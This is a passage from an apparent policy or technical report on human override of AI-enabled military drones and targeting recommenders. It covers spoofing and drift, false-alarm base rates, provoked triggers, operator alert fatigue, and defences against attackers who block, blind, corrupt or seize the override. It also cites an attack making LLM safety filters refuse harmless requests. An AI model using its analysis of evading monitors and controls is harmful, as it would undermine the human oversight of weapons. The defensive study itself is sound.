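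Analysts can produce even 32 targets a day only if they still know how to build one from scratch. Someone who has spent years approving a machine's list may never have done so. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly out of concern about cyber attacks on GPS. By then, officers had been graduating without it for more than 15 years. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a US Senate committee's draft defence bill would have the Pentagon study how AI affects such skills. A headquarters could test its own staff by switching the recommender off for a day during an exercise and checking how many targets they produce and how many are wrong.

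Skill doesn't help much if the analysts work from data the attacker has altered. If someone has changed the record of what a building is used for, a careful analyst will reach the same wrong answer as the AI. The staff need a read-only copy of their databases made before the attack, the original video and radar recordings, and at least one source that never passed through the suspect network. A clean copy also goes out of date, so one made two days ago won't show that a family moved into the building yesterday.

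### A graduated response for the patrol drone

The patrol drone can give up its abilities one at a time, starting with its weapon.

| What has happened | What the drone does |
|---|---|
| One unexplained warning, with the link working | Pauses its countdown and asks the operator to confirm |
| Three missing heartbeats | Holds fire and keeps flying |
| Satellite and inertial positions disagree | Holds fire and steers by inertial navigation |
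| Link silent, satellite navigation apparently sound | Patrols a reduced area for ten minutes, then returns |
| Link silent, satellite navigation lost or suspect | Returns after one minute, by inertial navigation |
| Turning for home | Locks its weapon until technicians unlock it on the ground |
| No authenticated contact at the landing strip | Circles at an agreed point, and lands in an emergency area if fuel runs low |

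The drone waits ten minutes in one case and only one minute in the other because of drift. With a steady drift rate,

position error = drift rate × time since the last reliable fix

If the drone waits one minute and then flies home, it drifts for 5 minutes 40 seconds at 20 metres a minute and arrives 113 metres off. A ten-minute wait before the same flight would put it 293 metres off.

A landing strip might be 20 metres wide, so the drone can't land by inertial navigation alone after either wait. It has to find the strip with its camera, or a pilot at the strip has to bring it in over a short-range link. If the camera can pick out the strip from 300 metres to one side, the drone will be well within that range after the shorter wait, but by only seven metres after the longer one.

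Real drift may also speed up. A fixed error in measured speed makes the position error grow steadily, but a fixed error b in measured acceleration adds roughly ½bt² after t seconds, so doubling the time quadruples that part. If b is 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, the drone returns with an extra 58 metres of error after the short wait. After the long wait, the extra error is well over 300 metres, and the drone could miss the strip.

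These calculations assume that the last fix was accurate. Earlier estimates suggested that a spoofer might shift the drone's position by 0.9 metres a second without setting off an alarm. If the inertial system corrected itself with these false fixes for ten minutes, the drone would start for home with a position error of 540 metres. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026), a simulation study of a drone without satellite navigation, warns that the residual can be small even when the real error is large. A second inertial estimate that took no satellite corrections would avoid the spoofer's error, but its own drift would reach 600 metres after half an hour.

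The drone needs a fresh position fix from something other than a satellite. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) corrects a small drone's drift by comparing the ground below with a height map, a method that won an autonomous-flight competition. Matching camera images to a map is less promising here because Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* that it fails over featureless ground such as desert.

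Their own system measures small local variations in the Earth's magnetic field and matches them to a map. In flight trials over Australia, its position errors were at least 11 times smaller than those of a high-grade inertial system, and the best flight ended 22 metres off. It also worked when its starting position was wrong by up to 4 kilometres, so it might correct the position of a drone that a spoofer had already led off course. The company that makes the system ran the trials, using a light aircraft rather than a drone. Results also depend on the map and the vehicle. In a sea trial described in *GNSS-free quantum gravity-aided navigation and fine-scale marine surveying* (2026), a gravity map cut the final error from 26 kilometres to 4, which is still too large for reaching a landing strip.

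### The drone that Iran captured

An enemy who knows how a drone returns may be able to use that knowledge to capture it. The usual example is the RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth surveillance drone that went down in Iran in December 2011.

The drone was American and on a CIA mission, and Iran had it. President Obama asked for it back, which was the first public confirmation that it was a US aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Iran to return spy drone* (2011). Iranian photographs showed it relatively intact.

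How Iran got the drone is disputed. Naharnet's *Obama Demands Iran Return Downed U.S. Drone* reported that Tehran first said it had shot the drone down and later said it had hacked the flight controls. An unnamed Iranian engineer gave a fuller account in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The engineer said that jamming cut the control link and put the drone on autopilot, and that false GPS signals then led it to land in Iran, at what its computer calculated was its home base in Afghanistan. According to the engineer, the landing damaged the drone's underside because the two places differed in altitude by a few metres.

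US officials blamed a malfunction, and one called the hijacking claim "ludicrous" in Fox News' *Iran Hijacked Spy Drone With GPS Hack? 'Ridiculous,' Official Says* (2011). Humphreys, who ran the 2012 spoofing test, also did not find the claim credible, because the drone probably had access to encrypted military GPS. But neither the CIA nor the Pentagon had explained how Iran captured the drone intact, according to *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), an announcement from WNCG, Humphreys's research group in Texas.

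Even the drone's fallback is uncertain. Carr (2011), in *Open Source Analysis of the RQ-170 Stealth Sentinel Loss to Iran*, quotes a newspaper report in which an unnamed US intelligence official said it had automatic self-destruct, holding-pattern and return-to-base mechanisms. The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) says that a Sentinel without a link was supposed to circle, not land itself, until the link came back or the fuel ran out. If so, the engineer's story has a problem, because the drone had no automatic landing to redirect. The Aviationist's guess is that jamming cut the link, that Iran may have spoofed the drone while it circled, and that it came down when its fuel ran out.

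The case doesn't show that anyone has exploited a military drone's return procedure, though parts of the story are plausible. UAS Vision reported that, eight months before the loss, a US Air Force advisory board had warned that the technology for jamming commercial satellite links was widely available. But the drone in the 2012 test used unencrypted civilian signals and was hovering rather than flying home.

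To capture a drone this way, an enemy must trigger its return and change where it lands. Jamming can trigger the return of almost any drone that depends on a radio link. Changing the destination is harder if the drone keeps checking its satellite position against its inertial one. A spoofer that shifted the patrol drone's apparent position by 0.9 metres a second, slowly enough to avoid setting off the alarm, would need about three hours to bring it down 10 kilometres from its real landing strip, but the flight home takes less than five minutes.

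An enemy who knows the route can still wait along it with a gun. Planners can make that harder by loading a different route and circling point before each flight. They can also require an authenticated signal from the strip before the drone lands. But if the enemy is jamming the strip's radio too, the drone ends up in the emergency area.

### Returning to service

After the drone lands, its unit will want to refuel it and send it up again. Technicians should first copy the computer's working memory, because switching the computer off erases it and some attacks leave no trace anywhere else. They should also save the sensor logs, the radio recordings and the console's record of what the operator saw. If the weapon or battery is dangerous, they may have to cut the power and lose some of this evidence.

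Next they look for the cause. If it is a failing gyroscope, they replace it and the drone can fly again. If it is a stolen key, every drone that uses that key needs a new key. If nobody can find the cause, the commander might let the drone fly unarmed for a while, or accept the risk because the troops below have no other aircraft overhead.

Engineers then reload the software and model files from signed copies that they made before the attack and kept off the network. Reloading also restores any flaw that let the attacker in. If someone may have poisoned the recogniser's training data before approval, the engineers have to test the model on new images whose labels they have checked themselves, and perhaps retrain it.

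Checking the sensors is simpler. If the drone is parked on a surveyed point, its satellite receiver should give that position to within a few metres, and its inertial estimate should drift by no more than 200 metres in ten minutes. Some faults appear only under vibration, so a short unarmed flight should follow.

After these checks, a person has to authorise the return to service. Permission to fly should be separate from permission to arm. Approvals given before the override should not carry over, because a truck that was a lawful target then may now be carrying civilians. At headquarters, officers recheck the recommendations from the corrupted period before they accept new ones.

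Some functions have to resume in the air, where there are no technicians, and a badly chosen rule can make the drone switch back and forth. Suppose it stops using satellite fixes whenever the score g passes 16.4 and resumes as soon as g falls below that. Under the 10-metre spoof from the earlier example, it would stop about every 30 seconds and usually resume a second later, so it would spend nearly all its time following the false signal.

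One remedy is a minimum waiting period, which engineers call a dwell time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) defines it as the shortest time a system needs to settle under one controller before it switches to another. A related version sets only the average time between switches, which allows an occasional quick switch.

Jäger and colleagues consider fixed waits too conservative and watch the machine's state instead. Their delivery robot returns control to the AI when

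V(x) ≤ α × c

V(x) measures how far the robot is from following its path correctly, and c marks the edge of a region from which the safety controller is certain to bring it back. The factor α lies between 0 and 1, so the robot has to be some way inside the region before control passes back, and small wobbles at the edge can't cause repeated switching.

The patrol drone could combine the two ideas by resuming satellite navigation only after 60 readings in a row below 9.21. If the signals are genuine and their errors are independent, this takes about 80 seconds on average. Under the 10-metre spoof, any given run of 60 readings has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

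Engineers developed these rules for machines whose readings fluctuate, but an enemy can switch off its transmitter for two minutes and then start again. The drone could double the required run of good readings after each new alarm and fly home after the third alarm in an hour. Its weapon should stay locked, however good the readings look, until an operator with a working, authenticated link decides to arm it again.

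## False triggers, accidental and provoked

Suppose a drone is programmed to fly home after its third alarm in an hour. If nobody is attacking it, the override is an accidental false trigger, and the army has given up a patrol for no reason. If an enemy set off the alarms to make the drone leave, the trigger is provoked. Records of past flights help designers predict accidental triggers, but they are much less help with provoked ones, because the enemy chooses when those happen.

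### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the enemy attacks one mission in 100. The drone's detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean missions. The table shows the results for 10,000 missions, first at this attack rate and then in a sector where the enemy attacks half of them.

| | 1 mission in 100 attacked | Half of missions attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks that raise an alarm | 95 | 4,750 |
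| Clean missions that raise an alarm | 495 | 250 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 16% | 95% |

The detector is the same in both columns. In the quiet sector there are 99 clean missions for every attacked one, so a small error rate on clean missions produces five false alarms for each real one. In general,

P(attack | alarm) = d × a / (d × a + f × (1 − a))

Here a is the share of missions attacked, d is the share of attacks detected, and f is the false-alarm rate on clean missions.

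The base-rate fallacy is mistaking a detector's accuracy for the chance that its alarm is right. Stefan Axelsson applied the idea to computer security in 2000. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), detectors that look for unusual behaviour have improved only slightly since then, and most still have false-alarm rates of around one in 100. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large organisation where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack.

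The drone's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for most of its alarms in the quiet sector to be right. On two-hour missions, that means going from one false alarm every 39 flight hours to about one every 200.

Nobody knows the true rate of attack in advance, and it differs by type of interference. Even airliners lose GPS fairly often. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association, gives a provisional figure of 57 signal losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, about twice the rate in 2021. Near a front line, jamming may affect most missions, so a jamming alarm there is usually right. Hijackings are presumably much rarer, so most hijacking alarms on those missions could still be false.

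### When to override anyway

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Let p be the probability that an attack is under way, Cf the cost of a needless override, and Cm the cost of a missed attack. Overriding is a mistake only if there is no attack, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × Cf. Carrying on is a mistake only if there is one, so its expected cost is p × Cm. Overriding is better when

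p × Cm > (1 − p) × Cf

which rearranges to

p > Cf / (Cf + Cm)

Suppose a missed attack on the patrol drone would do nine times as much harm as a needless trip home. The threshold for turning back is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. An alarm in the quiet sector means a 16% chance of attack, so the drone should turn back, even though about five in six of these alarms are false. If a needless trip home counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 1.45 units from carrying on and 0.84 from turning back.

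The right response to an alarm also depends on how often the enemy attacks. If the enemy attacked fewer than about six missions in 1,000, the same alarm would mean less than a 10% chance of attack, and the drone should carry on.

The rule requires only the ratio of the two harms, but an engineer can't measure that ratio. One harm may be to civilians on a road and the other to the army's own soldiers at a checkpoint. A commander should set the ratio before the mission, because otherwise it will be whatever default a programmer chose.

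For a ship's missile defence, a needless override can do more harm than a missed cyber attack, because it silences the gun. Suppose it does nine times as much harm. The threshold for an override becomes 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, so the gun should keep firing when the chance of a cyber attack is 16%. In the sector where half of missions are attacked, the same alarm means a 95% chance, so an override is narrowly justified. If a needless override did 99 times as much harm, the threshold would be 99% and the gun should keep firing there too.

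The harm from each kind of error also changes by the hour. When no enemy is within range, a silent gun does almost no harm, but a gun that shot at a passing airliner would cause a disaster. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) studies problems like this, where the damage an attack can do varies over time and the best detection threshold varies with it. A ship could use one setting in port and another within range of enemy missiles, but someone would have to remember to change it.

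US policy partly allows for this difference. The Department of Defense directive exempts operator-supervised systems from its senior review when they defend crewed ships or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for an ordinary response.

### Voting among detectors

Adding detectors can reduce errors, depending on how the system combines their outputs. Suppose each detector misses 5% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 2% of clean missions, and that their errors are independent.

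If either of two detectors can trigger the override, an attack gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. But either one can also raise a false alarm, so the false-alarm rate nearly doubles, to 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%. If both have to agree, the figures change in the opposite direction. Requiring two out of three means that an attack gets through only if at least two detectors miss it:

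3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.73%

The last column of the table applies the patrol drone's penalties to 10,000 missions with 100 attacks. The penalty is 1 unit for a needless override and 9 for a missed attack.

| Rule | Attacks missed | False alarms on clean missions | Chance that an alarm is real | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | 2% | 32% | 243 |
| Either of two | 0.25% | 3.96% | 20% | 394 |
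| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.04% | 96% | 92 |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 0.12% | 89% | 18 |

Two of three gives by far the lowest loss here, but not in every case. If the enemy attacks half of all missions, either-of-two gives a slightly lower loss (311 units against 332) and needs one fewer detector. With the ship's reversed losses and the original attack rate, requiring both of two gives a loss of 45 units, against 106 for two of three, because a false alarm is the worse error for the ship.

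These figures hold only if the detectors' errors are independent, as with the three approvals for a shot. If a disturbance in the upper atmosphere set off all three detectors at once on 1% of clean missions, the false-alarm rate when two of three must agree would rise from 0.12% to 1.1%. Spotorno and colleagues caution that building components as separate modules does not establish that they are independent.

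### A hundred drones

A false-trigger rate that is tolerable for one drone can be a nuisance in a fleet. If each of 100 drones has a 1% chance of a false trigger per mission, the chance that at least one turns back is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

On average, the mission loses only one drone, and the others can cover for it. The chance of losing five or more is about one in 290.

If all 100 drones instead rely on a single detector at headquarters with the same 1% false-alarm rate, the average loss is still one drone per mission. But the fleet now loses all its drones on an average of one mission in 100 and none on the rest. Separate detectors can also take out the whole fleet if its rules are careless. If any drone's alarm sends every drone home, the whole fleet goes home on 63% of missions.

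A fleet could instead recall all its drones only when at least five raise alarms. If false alarms were independent, they would trigger a recall about once in 290 missions. An attack on a single drone would not trigger a fleet-wide recall, which seems right because that drone can return alone. But drones running the same software in the same weather tend to make the same mistakes, so false recalls may be much more frequent than that.

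### Provoked triggers

An enemy can send the patrol drone home just by conspicuously failing one of its authentication, software or position checks, but has to get past all three to take it over.

*Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) reports emulated flights in which one type of sensor interference set off the drone's fail-safe every time, and the drone always landed safely. Another type also set off the fail-safe, but the drone crashed on every run because its controller could no longer steady it. A provoked trigger can therefore lead to a crash, not just a lost patrol, if the interference also disables whatever the fallback state relies on.

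Systems other than weapons have the same problem. Many medical imaging machines stop automatically when a safety alarm goes off. Stopping a machine during a procedure can endanger the patient, so *A New Methodology for Information Security Risk Assessment for Medical Devices* (2020) lists false alarms as a possible attack. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrates attacks that make the safety filters on AI language models reject harmless requests, which locks out legitimate users.

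The headquarters recommender has the same weakness. An enemy who learns that six buildings of one type will suspend its list could trigger the suspension without breaking into any computer. Parking military trucks outside six warehouses might be enough to make the staff go back to choosing targets by hand.

Past alarm rates are a poor guide here, partly because the enemy decides how many alarms there will be. A year of flights without an alarm may mean only that the enemy has not yet had a reason to send the drone away by triggering one.

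Provoked false alarms also tend to do more harm than accidental ones because the enemy can time them for when it most wants the drone gone. Accidental ones are equally likely on any night, so their average harm is low. Suppose a needless override does 1 unit of harm on most nights but 50 on the night when the drone is protecting a convoy. If a missed attack still does 9 units of harm, the threshold for an override on the convoy night is 50/(50 + 9), or 85%, instead of 10%. A drone left at 10% will turn back far too readily that night.

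A better detector would not solve this problem, because the alarm is correctly detecting interference. In the cost rule, p should be the probability that the drone will do harm if it continues, which can be low even when a crude burst of jamming makes interference certain.

### Three partial remedies

A limited response gives an enemy less to gain from provoking a false trigger. If holding fire for a minute sets the mission back a tenth as much as flying home and protects people just as well, the threshold for responding falls from 10% to about 1%. The drone can then hold fire on weak evidence and keep flying. This is the main reason to give up the weapon before giving up the mission. A limited response fails against an enemy who only wants the shooting to stop, since triggering a one-minute hold every minute prevents the drone from firing at all. A lower threshold also means more alarms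 that somebody has to review.

Confirmation from a second source works very well against accidental false triggers. Suppose a second detector, independent of the first and just as accurate (95% detection, 5% false alarms), checks an alarm in the quiet sector. If it also detects an attack, the probability of attack rises from 16% to 79%. If it does not, the probability drops back to 1%, where it was before the first alarm.

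Confirmation takes time, though, and the patrol drone has 15 seconds. An enemy may also be able to block the second source, so the system has to distinguish a second sensor that found nothing wrong from one that sent no reading. In a provoked trigger the jamming is real, so a second source that also detects it only confirms a correct reading. The second source would need to check for harm instead, for example by using camera images to confirm that the drone is still inside its square.

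Designers can also vary the threshold at random. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) cites a finding that this may force attackers to use less efficient attacks. Randomizing mostly helps against attackers who want to stay hidden, because an attacker who wants to be noticed can interfere strongly enough to pass any threshold the designer might pick.

Randomness could help with provoked triggers only if it made the drone sometimes carry on despite an alarm. A simple game shows how much this would help. The enemy chooses between a feint and a real takeover. The army loses 1 unit if the drone goes home after a feint, 9 units if it carries on during a real takeover, and nothing otherwise.

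If the drone always goes home, the enemy sends only feints and the army loses 1 unit each time. The army does best by going home on 90% of alarms, chosen at random. It then loses an average of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 units per feint and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 units per takeover attempt, so the enemy gains nothing by preferring either. The enemy does best by making 10% of its attempts real takeovers. At that probability, the expected losses compared in the cost rule are equal whether or not the drone goes home.

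The army reduces its loss by a tenth of a unit per alarm, but it deliberately lets one real takeover in ten go ahead. A commander would probably struggle to defend that to an inquiry. The game also leaves out the loss when a failed takeover sends the drone home, and counting it would favour going home every time. Responding at random makes more sense when a stop and a takeover do similar harm. If they do equal harm, responding to half of the alarms halves the loss.

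Changing settings has its own drawbacks. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* describes earlier work in which the defender weighs the downside of switching thresholds against false alarms and the impact of attacks. A weapon that responds differently to identical events is also harder for its crew to understand.

### How operators respond to repeated false alarms

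An enemy can also use false alarms to wear people out. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* defines a "nuisance" adversary, who keeps setting off alarms without doing damage, perhaps so that administrators will ignore or disable the alarms before a real attack. *RADAMS* (2021) models the same tactic in industrial plants, where a flood of harmless login failures could distract operators from a slow change in a reactor's temperature.

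Experiments with drone pilots suggest that the tactic could work. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search for targets and watch for equipment failures. Some had no alerts, some had perfect ones, and some had alerts that were wrong about 40% of the time. The table gives the results for failures that occurred while the pilots were inspecting a target.

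| Type of alert | Failures noticed | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11 s |
| Perfect | 100% | 5 s |
| Unreliable, mostly false alarms | 42% | 23 s |
| Unreliable, mostly missed failures | 58% | 15 s |

Pilots whose alerts were prone to false alarms did much worse than pilots with no alerts. They took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots who had never had a false one, and then spent longer checking that the failure was real. With a 16-second delay, the patrol drone's weapon would have fired before the operator looked up. When the pilots weren't busy, every group noticed every failure. Each group had only about ten people and ten failures, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

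False alarms can teach people to ignore alerts, and they can also worsen performance on other tasks while the alarm is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave some students an alarm that sounded falsely 32 times and correctly 40 times. Those students still agreed with 93% of the correct alarms and 35% of the false ones. But they did worse than students with a perfect alarm at a separate task, steering a moving target, even while the alarm was silent. They had apparently stopped trusting the alarm to sound when needed and kept checking the gauge themselves. A drone operator who did the same would have less attention for the video.

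Professionals who can observe events for themselves seem to cope better with false alarms. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of collision warnings to American air traffic controllers handling en-route flights were nuisances, as were 91% of low-altitude warnings. But Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 collision warnings from real air traffic, 47% of them false, and found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts responded less often or more slowly. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. They were watching the same aircraft on radar, so the alert was seldom their only evidence, whereas a warning light may be a military operator's only sign of a hijacking.

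Alert fatigue can also have causes other than false alarms. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) tracked the movements of 17 million mobile devices around more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. People hurried to shelter in the first months of the war but responded much less by the summer of 2022. The decline was steepest where people had spent the most time under alert, and the accuracy of the alerts did not explain it. The researchers estimate that 8–15% of civilian casualties in the later months could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. People responded nearly twice as strongly as usual on days with an additional nationwide warning, so rarer and more specific messages may restore some attention.

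Airline cockpits may offer the closest parallel to a military override under interference. False GPS positions can make an aircraft's ground-proximity system sound a "pull up" warning at cruising altitude, or stay silent when the ground is close. In *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, a CNN report by Hunt, pilots and aviation experts describe these false warnings on flights near conflict zones, including the area of the Iran war.

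The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), an aviation safety group, advises crews to switch off the system's forward-looking mode at cruising altitude, where their procedures allow it, to prevent false alerts. The advice is reasonable at 11,000 metres, but it means that distant jamming has led pilots to disable part of a safety system, possibly without anyone intending it. The workgroup called the number of false alerts "astounding" and warned that crews were coming to treat the risk as normal.

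A designer can spare operators some of this by letting the machine take small, reversible steps without sounding an alarm. The patrol drone might pause its countdown for two seconds while it checks a second sensor, and alert the operator only if the two sensors agree. With detectors like those in the second-source example, about four in five alerts would then be real.

### The false alarm of 1983

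Jensen and Sharp's example, a Soviet officer who disbelieved his computer, is the best-known case of a person stopping a false alarm. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's missile-warning satellites. The screen showed warnings of one American missile, then four more. The following account relies mainly on a case study by Chatham House, a London policy institute.

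Petrov looked for confirmation and at first seemed to find it in readings from other satellites, but those satellites belonged to the same warning system. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made Petrov more suspicious because he didn't think the system could be that reliable under the conditions. Bad weather prevented a visual check. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* recounts that ground radar, which did not depend on the satellites, showed nothing unusual.

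Petrov also knew things that the computer didn't take into account. A surprise attack would have used far more than five missiles, and they would not all have come from one base. The satellites had gone into service in a hurry, and many had already failed. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, Petrov spent most of his time working on the warning system's software. He reported a false alarm, although he later put the odds that the attack was real at "50/50". Investigators concluded that sunlight had reflected onto the satellites' sensors.

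Even at 50/50 odds, the cost rule supports his decision. Under that rule, an officer should confirm the attack only if its probability exceeds a threshold, which is very high when a false confirmation could help start a nuclear war.

Petrov's job, however, was to advise, and there were several levels of command between him and a launch decision. The satellites' warning may have reached the General Staff automatically. Soviet forces are also thought to have planned to launch once an attack was under way, rather than on a warning alone. His superiors might have recognised the false alarm without him. But he certainly prevented a mistaken confirmation at a very tense time, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

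His success also depended on luck and time. He was covering for a sick colleague, and another officer might have trusted the computer. He had roughly ten minutes, while the operator of the patrol drone has 15 seconds and may have no separate sensor to consult. His best argument, that nobody would attack with only five missiles, works only if the enemy doesn't know he will use it, because an enemy who did could begin with five.

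When Petrov dismissed his warning, nuclear weapons stayed unused, but an operator who dismisses a warning that someone has hijacked the patrol drone leaves an armed aircraft flying, possibly under the enemy's control. The operator therefore needs a good reason to think the warning is false, while Petrov needed only a good reason to doubt his.

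## Keeping an attacker from disabling or misusing the override

An operator who decides that a warning is real still needs a working override, and an attacker who has studied the drone may well target the override first. Attackers can defeat it in four general ways. They can block it so that the command never arrives, blind it by feeding its monitor false data, corrupt it by altering its software, or seize it by issuing its commands themselves.

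| Attack | What happens to the patrol drone | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | The operator orders it to hold fire, but the order never arrives | Authorisation that expires, several communication routes |
| Blinded | The boundary monitor reads a position inside the square after the drone has left it | A monitor with its own sensors |
| Corrupted | The override software reports that the weapon is locked when it isn't | Separate hardware, a physical interlock, control over updates |
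| Seized | The attacker orders it to fire, or sends it home when a convoy needs it | Authenticated commands, protected keys, a second approver for dangerous orders |

An army needs defences against all four. If it guards its keys perfectly, the enemy can still jam the link, which takes no keys.

### A separate monitor and a lock on the weapon

Anyone who breaks into the AI's computer can also reach a monitor that runs on it. Designers can therefore put the monitor on a second, much smaller computer and place a gate on the wire between the AI and the autopilot. The gate holds each steering command until the monitor approves it or replaces it with one from the safety controller. Without such a gate, Borghoff and colleagues' simulated drone hit a building every time.

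The monitor also needs its own sensors. If it uses the AI's position estimate, an attacker who controls the AI's computer controls what the monitor receives. It needs its own battery too, or the attacker could disable it by cutting the main power supply.

The designer still has to choose what the gate does if the monitor fails. The gate can block all weapon commands, since that only keeps the drone from firing. Steering is harder, because blocking every command will crash the drone and letting every command through removes the protection. A reasonable compromise is to let steering commands through, keep the weapon locked and end the mission.

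This design assumes that no false signal can deceive both sets of sensors and that nobody has tampered with both computers. The second assumption is doubtful if one supplier made both computers or if technicians service both with the same laptop. The extra hardware adds weight and cost, which an army will accept more readily on a large patrol drone than on a small, single-use one.

A physical interlock is simpler. A spring holds open a switch in the weapon's firing circuit, so no current can reach the weapon until the switch closes. No wire connects the AI's computer to the switch. The AI can request permission to fire, but only a separate chip can close the switch, and only after checking an authenticated order from the operator. If the chip loses power, the spring opens the switch again.

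*US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) discusses a related safeguard: sensors that detect a nuclear weapon's surroundings. Such a sensor can keep a missile warhead locked until it registers the acceleration of a real launch, which an intruder in the launch software can't fake. A drone's interlock could likewise stay open below a certain airspeed, which would protect technicians working on the drone.

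An interlock works only if every path to the weapon runs through it and somebody regularly checks that its contacts haven't stuck together. It also can't distinguish between targets, so once the operator has unlocked the weapon to hit a truck, the interlock won't prevent a shot at the bus beside it. And it does little to prevent damage by the aircraft itself, because a drone with a locked weapon can still fly into a crowd at 25 metres per second.

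The headquarters recommender has no firing circuit, but it can be left unconnected to the system that sends out strike orders, so that an officer has to type in each approved target by hand. This is tedious but possible at one recommendation every seven minutes. The gap protects people only if the officer thinks about each target instead of just copying it.

### Commands, keys and updates

Message tags and counters let the drone reject forged orders and recordings of orders it has already received. They don't expose an order that an attacker has held back and released later, because its counter value is still new to the drone. The drone can catch these delayed orders by sending the console a fresh random number and accepting only a reply that includes the number and arrives within, say, five seconds. This exchange needs a working link in both directions. It suits an order to arm the weapon,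 but an order to hold fire should work without it, because losing that order may lead to deaths, while receiving it late usually does little harm.

Another weakness of a shared secret key is that someone who captures a drone may be able to extract the key and forge orders to every other drone that uses it. Digital signatures avoid this problem. The console signs each order with a private key, and the drone carries only a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them.

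The enemy will then want the private keys, so the console should keep each one in a chip that signs messages without revealing the key. This prevents copying, but an intruder who controls the console, as the test team in the GAO report did, could still make the chip sign whatever they liked. That would be much harder for orders to arm if the chip signed them only when a person pressed a button wired directly to it. Orders to stop and orders to arm should also use different keys, because many people may need the stop key in a hurry, and anyone who steals it can disarm the drone but can't fire its weapon.

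Permission to fire can also be set to expire unless someone renews it, so that blocking the link eventually has the same effect as a stop order. If permission instead lasted until someone withdrew it, an attacker could keep the weapon armed by blocking the stop order. The patrol drone could use three time limits.

| Permission | When it ends | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | After three missing messages | How long the drone stays armed when its link fails |
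| Operator's approval to arm | After ten minutes | How long the weapon stays armed after the operator has left or lost the console |
| Signing keys for the mission | At the end of the day | How long a thief can use stolen keys |

The ten-minute limit should restart only when a person presses the button, not with each heartbeat. All three limits need a clock that the attacker can't stop, and none of them helps against an attacker who can issue renewals. They are also suitable only where it is safe for a permission to lapse. On a ship, a lapse could disable the missile defence because an officer was too busy to renew the permission, so a permission that lasts until someone withdraws it makes more sense there.

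Spare communication routes make a stop order harder to block. The drone might listen for the order on its main radio, on a satellite link and through a neighbouring drone, and obey it if it arrives by any of them. This assumes that one jammer can't block all three. Each extra receiver also gives an attacker another way in, so the spare ones should accept only "hold fire" and "return". An attacker who forges messages on a spare route can then send the drone home but can't make it shoot.

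A bad software update can undo all of these protections, because it can replace the software that enforces them. A careful update process therefore has several steps:

1. The maker signs the new version.
2. The army tests it and adds its own signature.
3. Technicians install it on the ground, by cable. The drone checks both signatures and rejects any version older than its current one, so that nobody can bring back a flaw that engineers have already fixed.
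4. Two or three drones fly with it for a week before the others get it.

The override's own software should change rarely, and under a key that the team writing the AI doesn't hold.

The army's signature is useful only if its tests would reveal a malicious change, and a well-hidden backdoor may pass them. Slow updates are also a risk because they leave flaws in place for longer. Vignard quotes an estimate that software flaws last ten months on average before anyone discovers and patches them. She adds that the longer a weapon stays deployed, especially out of contact, the more time an enemy has to find and exploit a flaw.

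### When two safeguards fail together

Backups look extremely effective on paper. Suppose the patrol drone has two channels that can stop a shot, a radio order and an onboard timer, and each fails 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01%, which is one attempt in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from something they share, such as the chip that controls the weapon's lock. Engineers call a failure like this a common-cause failure, and they call the shared fraction the beta factor, β. If each channel fails with probability p, then

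P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared failures, which defeat both channels at once. The second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. In this example the sum is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about 0.11%. This is about eleven times the result of the first calculation, and more than 90% of it comes from shared failures. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

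| Design | Chance that every channel fails |
|---|---|
| Two channels, a tenth of failures shared | 0.108% |
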